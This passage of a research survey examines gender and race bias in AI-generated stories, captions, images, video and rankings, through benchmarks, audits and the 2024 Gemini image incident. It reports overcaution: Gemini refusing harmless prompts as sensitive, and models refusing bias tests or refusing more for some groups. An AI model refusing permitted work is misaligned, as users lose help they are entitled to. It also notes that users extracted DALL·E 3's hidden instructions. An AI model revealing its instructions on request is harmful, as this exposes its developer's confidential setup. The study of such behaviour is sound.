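A realistic target suits profiles that stand in for real people. Companies use invented customers and workers to design products, and if nearly all the invented housekeepers were Hispanic, a designer who relied on them would plan for the wrong group. Labour statistics also give the auditor a number that does not depend on opinion.

The objection is that such statistics also reflect past unfairness, as the salaries in van der Linden and colleagues' profiles illustrate. In the occupations with suitable data, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. Three of the four models gave men and women the same median salary within an occupation. If realism were the only standard, those three models would be wrong, and a developer would have to lower the salaries they gave women to correct them. Van der Linden and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating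 the labour statistics as a description, not a goal.

#### Equal shares

The case for equal shares is stronger in fiction, because a story about a female bear does not misinform anyone. An equal target also does not limit anyone to roles their group has held before. Finkley and colleagues want developers to spread gender more evenly across characters instead of avoiding gender.

Parity would be misleading, though, if applied to a set of profiles meant to represent American nurses. It also doesn't settle how to treat neutral characters. A model that called every animal "it" would satisfy parity because it would have no gap between male and female, yet it would show no girls. Finkley and colleagues propose counting neutral characters as one part of the distribution without favouring them. They do not say how large that part should be, so a model with 33% neutral characters and one with 5% could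 both meet their standard.

#### Treating groups differently when it matters

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that whether a model should treat groups differently depends on the question. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences. Ignoring them can give a wrong answer, because the American military draft applies only to men, for example, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates.

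Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set the correct answer picks out one group, and in the other half it treats two groups the same. If A is the number of questions on which a model correctly picks out a group, the two scores are:

- **Difference awareness:** A divided by all the questions that call for a distinction.
- **Contextual awareness:** A divided by A plus the number of times the model picks out a group when it should not.

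A model that always treats groups the same scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1. But if 1,000 questions have a right group and 1,000 don't, the second model's contextual awareness is only 1,000 / 2,000, or 0.5.

Four of the eight sets are descriptive, with answers that an expert could look up. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on a value judgment. One has questions about whether Black or White Americans should be recruited more actively into an occupation, and another has questions about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the first set's answer key. The team accepts that people can dispute these values and advises users to choose the sets that suit their purpose rather than average all eight.

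A low score on the normative sets may not mean that a model fails to recognise a relevant difference between groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, decide whether group membership should matter before answering. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even against a method that showed the model a pair of examples from the same set. Difference awareness would also rise if a model began to distinguish between groups in every question, so the improvement means little without the contextual awareness scores.

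Difference awareness has a more basic limit for invented characters. It can help a model recognise when gender is relevant, but not decide how many of the engineers in its stories should be women. Wang, Phan and colleagues deliberately left out open requests, such as completing a sentence about a woman's job, because the prompt does not specify whether the answer should show the world as it is or as it ought to be. A request for a story about an engineer does not specify this either.

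When there is no correct distribution to aim for, the user can choose one. In *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025), the user sets the distribution of attributes, and the program draws each person's attributes from it before any model writes the profile. A designer can then match the makeup of the American workforce, and a children's author can choose an even split. The model's defaults no longer determine how often each attribute appears, but the model still writes the biography, so stereotyped descriptions can remain.

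## From pictures to words: captioning and visual question answering

A reader can check a caption against its picture, unlike a story about an engineer, which has no correct answer. If a program describes a woman at a laptop as "a man sitting at a desk", it is wrong. Captioning programs learn from pictures that people have described, so they can repeat the stereotypes in those descriptions when they caption new pictures, including in captions that blind people rely on.

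### How a woman at a laptop becomes a man

A captioning model chooses each word as a language model does, except that the probabilities also depend on the picture. The choice between "man" and "woman" therefore depends on both the person's appearance and how people usually describe such scenes. Suppose captions about laptops mention men three times as often as women, and a blurred figure is, judging by appearance alone, twice as likely to be a woman as a man. Together these give odds of 3 to 2 in favour of "man". A model that always writes the most likely word will then write "man" for every such picture.

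*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measured this kind of error on a set of COCO photographs with about three men for every woman. A standard captioning model described 34% of the women as men, but only 4% of the men as women. It also exaggerated links between gender and objects. People describing someone with a motorcycle used a male word 40% of the time, while the model did so 81% of the time. In about 60% of cases, the part of the picture that most influenced the word "man" lay outside the person.

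Captioning models learned to name a gender without evidence partly from human captions. People wrote "man" for snowboarders whose clothes hid any sign of gender, and models trained on those captions learned to do the same.

Training on equal numbers of men and women barely changed the error rate. The team therefore developed Equalizer, which trains the model to give "man" and "woman" equal probability when a patch covers the person, and to give the correct word a much higher probability than the wrong one when the person is visible. The model can still write "person".

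| | Correct gender | Wrong gender | No gender named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, standard model | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Women, Equalizer | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Men, standard model | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Men, Equalizer | 59% | 5% | 36% |

Burns and colleagues did not count neutral words as errors, so Equalizer's error rate fell partly because it named gender less often. Among captions of women that did name a gender, the share with the wrong one also fell, from 42% to 18%. When the person in the image was covered, however, Equalizer still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman".

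### Measuring what the other words reveal

A caption can get the gender right and still add a stereotyped detail. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, developed a measure of this called LIC, for "leakage for image captioning". It works as follows:

1. Mask every gendered word in the human and machine captions.
2. In the human captions, replace any word the captioning model never uses with a placeholder. People have a larger vocabulary, which would otherwise give away more clues.
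3. Train one classifier on the human captions and another on the machine captions to predict the person's labelled gender from the remaining words.
4. Score each caption by the probability the classifier gave the correct gender, or zero if it chose the wrong one, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the human average from the machine average.

The example below is invented.

| Person | Human caption | Probability of correct gender | Machine caption | Probability of correct gender |
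|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | A ___ cooks for friends | 0.6 | A ___ in a kitchen | 0.8 |
| Woman | A ___ waits for a train | 0.4, scored 0 | A ___ with an umbrella | 0.7 |
| Man | A ___ repairs a bicycle | 0.7 | A ___ on a motorcycle | 0.7 |
| Man | A ___ plays football in the rain | 0.6 | A ___ in a park | 0.4, scored 0 |

The human captions average 0.475 and the machine captions 0.55. LIC is the difference, 0.075, or 7.5 when multiplied by 100. A positive value indicates amplification, meaning that the machine captions reveal more about gender than the human ones. If the words contained no clue, a classifier would be right half the time and assign each answer a probability of 0.5, for a score of 25 on the same scale.

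Hirota and colleagues tested nine models on COCO. The human captions already scored about 39, and all nine models scored higher. These are four of them:

| Model | Wrong gender | LIC |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3% | 3.7 |
| OSCAR | 1.4% | 9.2 |
| NIC+ (NIC with extra training) | 12.9% | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7% | 11.8 |

Equalizer reduced gender errors but raised LIC to the highest value of any model. Hirota and colleagues suggest that once the model had assigned a gender, it added words typical of that gender, even for things not in the picture. The increase appeared with all three text encoders tried in the classifier. The claim that every model amplifies bias is less well supported, because NIC scored −0.8 with one of those encoders.

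To find the source of the bias, they covered the person and the most gender-linked object in each picture. This lowered the score of OSCAR's captions from 48.5 to 39.0, which is roughly the level of the human captions but still well above 25. The team concluded that the language part of the model was a major source of bias, but the test doesn't establish this because the rest of the scene was still visible. Covering the person alone accounted for most of the drop, so the bias beyond that of the human captions seems to depend on the model seeing the person.

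#### What LIC leaves out

LIC ignores wrong gender words because it masks them, so Equalizer could improve on one measure and do worse on the other. It also cannot distinguish false details from true ones. If women in the pictures carry more umbrellas, a model that mentions every umbrella may score higher than people who mention only some.

The placeholder in step 2 can exaggerate amplification by removing clues to gender from the human captions. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, give the example of captions about changing a tire and changing a diaper. If the model uses neither "tire" nor "diaper", the same placeholder replaces both words. Using close equivalents instead raised the human scores by 4% to 6% on average.

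LIC also cannot separate the two directions of amplification, from gender to object and from object to gender. Nair and colleagues adapted the directional approach from image labelling for captions and tested 13 models. For eight of them, objects predicted gender more strongly than in human captions. In the gender-to-object direction, all 13 scored below human captions, which seems to contradict Hirota and colleagues.

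That second result doesn't show that models link gender to objects less than people do. The formula multiplies a classifier's accuracy by how often the captions mention an object. If accuracy lies between 50% and 100%, differences in accuracy alone cannot push the score below −33, yet 11 of the 13 models scored lower. The scores must therefore also reflect how often models mention objects at all.

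### When the picture does not show gender

Many newer vision-language models avoid stating a person's gender when the image doesn't show it. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested whether such models still carry a stereotype when their wording is neutral. They generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a person removed any with visible signs of gender.

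When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models gave neutral descriptions almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA, described 80% of the delivery drivers as men. The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female". The table shows the share of "female" answers.

| | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
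| Pilot | 7% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

The models reversed the workforce's gender skew for hairdressers and cleaners instead of amplifying it. But all four answered "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers, which no simple stereotype about the two jobs would predict. Build, posture or clothing in these pictures may also have influenced the answers.

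The team then compared the answers with the models' internal activity. They converted the activity for each small patch of a picture into the space the model uses for words, and found the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female terms. If 14 are female and 6 are male, the patch scores (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. In pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the strongest patches leaned female in the middle layers, but this faded or reversed near the output, while male associations did not fade in the same way.

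To test whether this activity affected the answers, the researchers removed one gender-related direction from a middle layer of Qwen2-VL. "Female" answers for nurses fell from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction instead raised "female" answers for three other occupations from 22% to 100%, while a random change of equal size had almost no effect. The first test used only 20 pictures per occupation, but together the tests are good evidence that the middle-layer activity influences the answer. They don't show what weakens it later.

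The language patterns that explained the laptop error cannot fully explain this result, because when the model received only the word "nurse" or "florist", the female association grew stronger towards the output. A general tendency to treat an unknown person as male could still play a part. In one explanation, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then answered "male".

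### How examples in the prompt change the answer

Users can show a model how to do a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. This technique, called in-context learning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models up to eight examples. The examples showed only men, only women, or equal numbers of each, or were chosen at random.

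One test showed the model a picture of a person at work and gave it a phrase such as "The doctor and". The researchers compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. Another test asked the model for captions. The table shows the error rates with eight examples, and the pronoun results are for pictures of two people.

| | Male examples | Female examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns for women, Qwen-VL | 85.5% | 9.7% |
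| Pronouns for men, Phi-3.5 | 9.4% | 67.5% |
| Captions of women, Phi-3.5 | 2.25% | 0.79% |

Including examples of one gender in the prompt mostly increased errors on the other. On single-person pictures, MiniCPM's error rate without examples was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. With eight examples of women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The training data cannot account for this reversal, because only the prompt had changed.

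The much smaller effect on captions may be partly due to the scoring. The pronoun test allows only "his" or "her", but a caption can say "person", which Xiang and colleagues counted as correct.

Xiang and colleagues found no comparable effect in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Across three models, the choice of examples changed the gap between men and women by at most 1.8 points. They conclude that gendered examples matter only when the answer uses gendered language. But their test only counts wrong answers, so it would not detect whether those answers became more stereotyped.

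Choosing the examples most similar to the new picture did not help. The available examples showed 538 men and 267 women, and for Phi-3.5 this method produced about as large a gap as using only examples of men. A developer might not notice the gap, because CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a caption matches its picture, hardly changed.

### Testing models that decline to answer

Older tests often ask for a judgment about a stranger, such as whether the person in a photograph is a CEO or a secretary. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried 300 prompts from each of four such tests. Depending on the test, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 49–97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none to 81–100%. Answers such as "unsure" were counted as unusable.

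Instead, they presented the photograph as a picture of the user. The prompt mentioned the attached photo, then asked for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term or the answer to an exam question. None of these tasks concerned the person pictured, and no model refused. The researchers then checked whether the results differed with the user's apparent gender or race.

They scored the stories on how unevenly each job, level of education or other trait was spread across users. With two genders, an even split scores 0 and a trait found only in stories for one gender scores 100. GPT-5 averaged 14.5 for gender, equivalent to a 57 to 43 split. InternVL3.5-14B averaged 48, or 74 to 26. GPT-4o tended to write about mechanics for men and about nurses for women.

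All 20 models showed some difference, but the exact scores need careful interpretation. A job that appears in only two stories has a 50% chance of scoring 100 even if the photograph made no difference, so a model that invents many rare jobs could look more biased. The researchers also allowed the character's gender to match the user's. If a model writes about a man for a male user and then makes him a mechanic, the stereotype may be about the character rather than the user.

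### Whether neutral answers remove the stereotype

A neutral answer is sometimes correct. Nobody can tell from a photograph which of two strangers is more intelligent, and when someone's gender is hidden, "person" is accurate and avoids a wrong guess. But when gender is visible, a blind user who hears only "person" misses something that a sighted user can see.

Refusals can reduce harm while hiding a bias. Suppose a model would call 40 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men secretaries, but refuses to answer for 60 people in each group. If the refusals include 35 of the 40 women and 5 of the 10 men it would have called secretaries, it calls 5 of the remaining 40 people in each group secretaries. A test that counts only the answers finds no gender gap. Users see far fewer stereotyped labels, but the tendency could return when a question is worded differently.

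The models that gave neutral descriptions but answered "male" when pressed show that this can happen. The stereotype may also affect search and ranking systems, which can use a model's internal representations directly, without any written answer. In a preliminary test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 70% to 80% of the pictures closest to those of the ambiguous florists and preschool teachers showed women. But the reference pictures showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the setting may explain the matches.

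There is also evidence that cautious models are less biased. In the stories, the four proprietary models averaged 19.0 across gender and race, compared with 29.3 for the 16 open ones. Hirota, Boone and colleagues suggest that continued monitoring and correction may explain the difference, but they could not isolate the cause. But refusing more often did not guarantee a low score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most of the older questions, scored 21.6 for gender, the same as the open model Gemma 3 27B.

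Xiang and colleagues checked whether neutral wording explained an apparent improvement. When they replaced the photographs in the prompt with generated pictures, most models named gender less often, which by itself lowers the error rate. They therefore looked only at captions that named a gender. With eight female examples, Phi-3.5's gap between men and women fell from 2.5 points to 1.6. Most other changes were below 0.3 points, too small to be convincing given that one of Phi-3.5's earlier results had a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs.

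Models can also refuse more often for some groups than for others. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused to answer for 51% of pictures of Asian people and 35% of pictures of Black people, while four of the six models tested rarely refused for anyone. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text models often refused more when a request concerned a marginalised group, such as transgender people. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), GPT sometimes refused and sometimes answered the same prompt and picture, so a single run may not capture the pattern. Auditors therefore need to repeat their questions and report refusals and neutral answers separately for each group, rather than discard them or count them all as correct.

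## From words to pictures: text encoders, prompt rewriting and Gemini's 2024 images

When someone requests a picture of a botanist, a text encoder or language model turns the words into numbers before the picture is generated. In some products, a chatbot rewrites the request first. Training also uses captions and scoring models that measure how well a picture fits its text. A stereotype in any of these could end up in a picture or video.

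### What would prove that a stereotype crossed over

A language model and an image generator can share a stereotype even if neither passed it to the other. Suppose 90% of the engineers in a language model's stories are men, and so are 90% of the engineers an image generator draws. The image generator may have picked up the skew from the language model, or each may have learned it separately, one from web text and the other from web pictures. A high correlation across many occupations wouldn't show which happened, because both kinds of data describe the same jobs.

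A convincing test changes only the language component. The researcher keeps the generator, prompts, starting noise and settings the same, makes the component favour women more, and counts the women in the pictures, then repeats the test with the component favouring men more. If the number of women rises in the first case and falls in the second, and an unrelated change of the same size has no effect on gender, the component is passing its skew to the pictures.

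That would show that the route can carry a stereotype, but not how much of the ordinary skew comes through it. Measuring that requires a neutral component. Suppose 10% of the engineers a generator draws are women, and replacing its encoder with a neutral one raises the share to 14%. The original encoder then accounts for only 4 of the 40 points between 10% and an even split, even if a heavily altered encoder would raise the share to 60%.

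### The text encoder and the captions it reads

*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) shows that replacing even one Latin letter in a prompt with a look-alike from another script can shift the culture shown in the picture, although a reader would hardly notice the swap. The new letter can affect the picture only through the text encoder, so the paper's remedy leaves the generator unchanged and retrains a copy of the encoder to treat the look-alike as the Latin letter.

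This can happen if the encoder merely represents the foreign letter differently, even if it contains no cultural stereotype. The generator learned from captions that passed through the same encoder, so it may have linked that representation to pictures whose captions contained the letter.

*LightFair* (2025) also retrained only the encoder of Stable Diffusion, this time to reduce bias in the pictures, and found that it did. This is good evidence that the encoder can change the skew, but weaker evidence that the encoder caused it, because an encoder pushed towards male nurses could offset a skew that the image network had learned from its training pictures. The paper also concludes that the encoder introduces bias and the image network amplifies it, but this conclusion compares a score for encoded text with a score for finished pictures, and the two may not be on the same scale.

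Machine-written captions are another route by which stereotypes can reach an image generator. When developers replace a picture's alt-text with a description from a captioning model, the generator learns the captioner's habits instead of those of people on the web. This could remove one source of amplification. People mention a mechanic's gender more often when the mechanic is a woman, so women are under-represented in pictures captioned simply "a mechanic". A captioner that named gender equally often for men and women would correct this.

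A captioner that wrote "man" for anybody in overalls would cause a different problem, because the generator would have few pictures labelled as women mechanics to learn from. To isolate the effect of the captions, a researcher could train the same generator twice on the same pictures, once with the original alt-text and once with machine-written captions. None of the studies described here did this, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

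### Language models that interpret the prompt

Many recent image generators encode prompts with a language model instead of a simpler encoder such as CLIP. The developer usually gives this model a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't see. It might tell the model to describe colours and positions in detail, for example. Park, An and colleagues tested whether these instructions add stereotypes in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025).

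They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "A botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten pictures per prompt with each of eight models. Another model labelled each person's gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score ran from 0 for equal shares to 1 for the greatest possible skew and left out any attribute the prompt specified.

The four generators with a language model were more skewed on average than the four without one. But the two sets also differ in training data, size and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the language model's effect. A better test compares the same generator with and without its system prompt.

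| Average bias score | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| No system prompt | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| New system prompt for each request | 0.844 | 0.790 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the score by only about 0.01, and SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. Nearly all the skew must therefore come from elsewhere, possibly including the language model itself. For the developers' own instructions, this comparison doesn't support Park and colleagues' claim that system prompts have a strong influence.

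The last row of the table is better evidence for the route itself. In FairPro, the built-in language model looks for likely stereotypes in each request and writes a new instruction to counter them. The image generator stays the same, so the improvement comes through the language side. The wording of the instruction matters, though. On the simplest prompts, using the same fairness instruction for every request raised the score from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA1.5.

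Park and colleagues also converted the models' internal representation of each prompt back into text and compared that text with the picture. The demographic attributes agreed in 64% of cases, which they took as a sign that the bias starts in the text stage. Chance could produce much of this agreement. If 75% of the texts described men and 75% of the pictures showed men, and the two were unrelated, they would still agree on gender 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

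### OpenAI's rewritten prompts

A chatbot can also rewrite a prompt before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the language model GPT-4, working in ChatGPT, expanded vague requests into detailed descriptions for the image model DALL·E 3 to draw. The people in early users' pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed GPT-4 to describe a wider range of people. GPT-4 then turned a request for a portrait of a veterinarian into several descriptions of different people, although DALL·E 3's own associations had not changed.

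Prompt rewriting depends on the image model following the added words. Kolli and colleagues tested this on four open generators with 220 prompts that stated an attribute, such as "a photo of a male bartender". Their automatic labels matched the stated attribute in 86% to 92% of the pictures. But they chose attributes that the generators already tended to produce for each role, so a prompt rewritten to go against a stereotype may work less well.

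Rewriting can also change things it should leave alone. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Describing one person can also affect how another is depicted. When a prompt for a concert scene called the guitarist Asian, the violinist also tended to look Asian, but calling the guitarist African had no such effect.

OpenAI published scores for how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step by GPT-4 raised it to 75.3. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because the extra step made the system slower and more complicated. The scores measure only the prompts, so they don't show how much the mix of people in the pictures changed.

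Details of the instructions come from users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that DALL·E 3 revealed its instructions on request and gave the same text to different accounts, which suggests the text was genuine. The version it published called for specifying gender and race "in an unbiased way" where bias had been a problem, for example in prompts about occupations.

*ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes an even more specific rule, which a user extracted in December 2023. It required the language model to assign different ancestries with equal probability, and it was gone by the following month. The article also traces the practice back to July 2022, when OpenAI announced a system-level change to DALL·E 2 for requests that did not specify race or gender. That change aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population rather than to represent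 each group equally.

Users of OpenAI's programming interface can sometimes see the rewriting because the service returns the revised prompt. Popular AI cites a case in which a developer asked for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the revised prompt gave the children five different ethnic backgrounds. The revised prompt is stronger evidence of rewriting than the picture alone because it shows the added words.

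Prompt rewriting hinders people who know exactly what they want. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting reduced its advantage by 58%. That figure covers all kinds of added detail, not just descriptions of people.

### Gemini's pictures of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, using an image model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users who asked for historical figures had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Users also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. The pictures spread widely online, and Google paused all image generation of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

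The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests that "should clearly not show a range", which explains the historical errors. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive, which explains the refusals.

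Two of Raghavan's examples are requests for football players and for someone walking a dog. Neither calls for a particular ethnicity, so varied pictures are reasonable. A request for Vikings doesn't state an ethnicity either, but the historical setting limits what an accurate picture can show. A model tuned to vary ethnicity whenever the prompt doesn't specify it will also vary it for Vikings.

Suppose a program gives every person whose ancestry is unstated one of five ancestries with equal probability. In a picture of a modern office, this produces a varied staff. In a picture of four Vikings, the chance that all four have European ancestry is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every picture is historically inaccurate. To avoid this, the program would have to check whether the setting already limits who could be there. Tests of difference awareness measure a similar ability in language models.

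Google has not confirmed that Gemini rewrote prompts in this way. Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean rewriting prompts, retraining the image model or both. Hidden rewriting would explain the pictures, and OpenAI's documented use of it makes that explanation plausible, but it is still an inference from Gemini's output.

Google withdrew only pictures of people and promised extensive testing before bringing them back. It later restored them, and by January 2026 outside researchers could generate large numbers of pictures of people with a Gemini model.

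### What recent generators draw

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 that month. He used four prompts that named no occupation, gender or race, and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model. He then used DeepFace to label the people in the pictures. The table shows the share of people it labelled as women.

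| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym changed GPT Image 1.5's pictures from almost all men to mostly women. Because only that word differed, this is clear evidence that wording affects the gender shown. It doesn't show whether the association lies in the part of the system that interprets the prompt, in the image training or in a hidden rewriting step.

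DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people in each model's images as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. These results come from a different model than the 2024 images did, and from the programming interface rather than the chatbot, so they are only weak evidence that Google overcorrected after 2024. The race labels are also doubtful, because DeepFace labelled nearly all of Gemini's people as white even though their skin was darker on average than that of GPT Image 1.5's people. Balestri suggests that blush and other make-up on the many women explain part of the difference in measured skin tone.

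*Newer Is Not Fairer* includes a much smaller test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-image-1. Men made up 68.5% of its pictures across five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the four versions of Stable Diffusion. The test used only 20 pictures per occupation, so the figure for each occupation has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to show which stereotypes had weakened.

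OpenAI has meanwhile published less about the people its models draw by default. Its 2023 system card described the skew and the company's attempt to correct it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report tests for pictures that break OpenAI's rules on subjects such as violence, sexual content and hate, but no test of who appears when a user asks for a doctor. Outsiders therefore have to infer the defaults from the images the models produce.

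Newer systems also make the routes harder to separate. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), image generation is built into the language model GPT-4o, whereas DALL·E 3 was a separate model. An auditor can still record the revised prompts where the programming interface returns them, count the gender words that rewriting added, and check how often the pictures match them. Any skew that remains when the revised prompt doesn't mention gender must come from a later stage.

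### Scoring models and preference training in video

The clearest evidence that one component can pass its skew to another comes from video. After the main training, developers often tune a video generator to produce frames that a scoring model rates highly. The scoring model learns to predict which of two still pictures people choose as the better one for a caption. If it gives frames for "a person is baking" a higher score when the baker is a man, the tuning pushes the generator to show more men.

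Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, followed this process from people's choices to finished videos. People preferred pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities in one dataset of choices, HPDv2, and pictures of women for 11 of 18 in another, Pick-a-Pic. The scoring models trained on these datasets, HPSv2.0 and PickScore, also tended to favor men and women respectively.

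The team then tuned the same video generator separately with three existing scoring models and counted the men and women in videos of 42 activities. The prompts specified an ethnicity but no gender.

They also trained two scoring models on 2.94 million pairs of pictures that showed the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. For one model, they always labeled the picture of the man as better, and for the other, the picture of the woman. Both models also trained on the same additional pairs from HPDv2.

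The middle column below shows how much higher each model scored men than women, in standard deviations. The last column gives the paper's skew scores converted to percentages.

| Scoring model | Preference for men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
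| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows come close to the ideal test because the generator and the training pictures were the same and only the gender preference was reversed. Men's share in the videos moved in the expected directions, rising by 8 points with one scoring model and falling by 25 with the other. The preferences came from captioned still pictures, so they also carried over from one medium to another.

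The size of the effect is less predictable. HPSv2.1 preferred women only slightly but reduced men's share more than the model trained to prefer women strongly, so something else about the scoring models must also matter. Cai and colleagues did not train a neutral scoring model because they argue it would reinforce the male majority. The result for HPSv2.1, which was close to neutral, counts against that prediction.

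The published video generator T2V-Turbo showed more men than the generator it came from, at 92% compared with 88%. Its developers had tuned it with HPSv2.1 and two other scoring models, but HPSv2.1 alone reduced the share of men in the controlled experiment. An auditor who compared only the published models might therefore have attributed the increase to the wrong component.

The paper's results on ethnicity need to be recalculated. It defines the score as a group's share minus one seventh, because there are seven groups, but some reported scores are as low as −0.43, which would require a negative share. The scores are possible if the team instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared. In that case, white people made up 89% of the original generator's videos and 93% after tuning with HPSv2.1. The paper presents this as an improvement because the score fell from 0.64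 to 0.43.

Tuning also made the people more consistent within each video. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos with the same gender label in every frame rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Viewers would probably see this as better quality, but the greater consistency also applied to the men who appeared in 96% of the videos.

### Sora, and the gap in the evidence on speech

Researchers cannot swap the parts of a closed system such as OpenAI's video generator Sora. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 3,660 five-second videos. They used CLIP to represent 20 frames from each video, then scored how much more similar videos of each occupation were to videos of men than to videos of women. Across occupations, this score correlated at 0.93 with men's share of American workers in the occupation.

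The correlation shows that Sora's ranking of the jobs is similar to the labour market's, but not whether Sora exaggerates the differences. The score can also understate an extreme skew. Human reviewers saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for doctors, engineers and software developers, yet the scores for these jobs indicated only a small to medium male association. Sun and colleagues suspect that work clothes affected the CLIP comparison.

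They then added a general instruction to avoid bias to each prompt. This increased the share of women and Black people in the videos for every occupation, whatever their share had been before. Videos of jobs associated with men became more balanced, but the link between women and nursing grew stronger, as did the link between Black people and work as janitors or postal workers. Gemini's correction was also applied without regard to context, but there it produced historically false images.

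In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) had less success with a gentler instruction. They asked Sora for a CEO at work and added that the person could be male or female, and all ten videos showed men. Ten videos are too few to conclude that the instruction had no effect, because even if Sora showed women about 26% of the time with this prompt, it would still produce ten men in a row about 5% of the time. Stating the gender outright, as in "A male nurse", worked.

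There is much less evidence on speech. Both Sora audits and the study of preference training labelled only what people looked like, so they cannot show whether a generated nurse is more likely to have a woman's voice. Sun and colleagues note that Sora 2 adds sound but leave speech for future research. A researcher could test whether a job title affects the voice by giving a speech generator the same sentences to read, changing only the speaker's stated occupation, and having listeners label the voice's perceived gender.

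## Recommendations by language models: fairness of lists and rankings

When a language model recommends films, jobs or job applicants, it returns a list, and people look mostly at the top. Researchers therefore need to check the order of the list as well as count who appears, as they do with pictures and stories. A list can be unfair to the people who receive it (consumer-side fairness), such as a woman who asks which jobs would suit her, or to whoever is on it (provider-side fairness), such as the applicants an employer sees.

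### What a place on the list is worth

Exposure is the expected attention an item receives because of its position in a list. A common convention is to weight each rank by 1/log₂(1 + rank). In the list below, two items belong to group A and two to group B.

| Rank | Group | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 |
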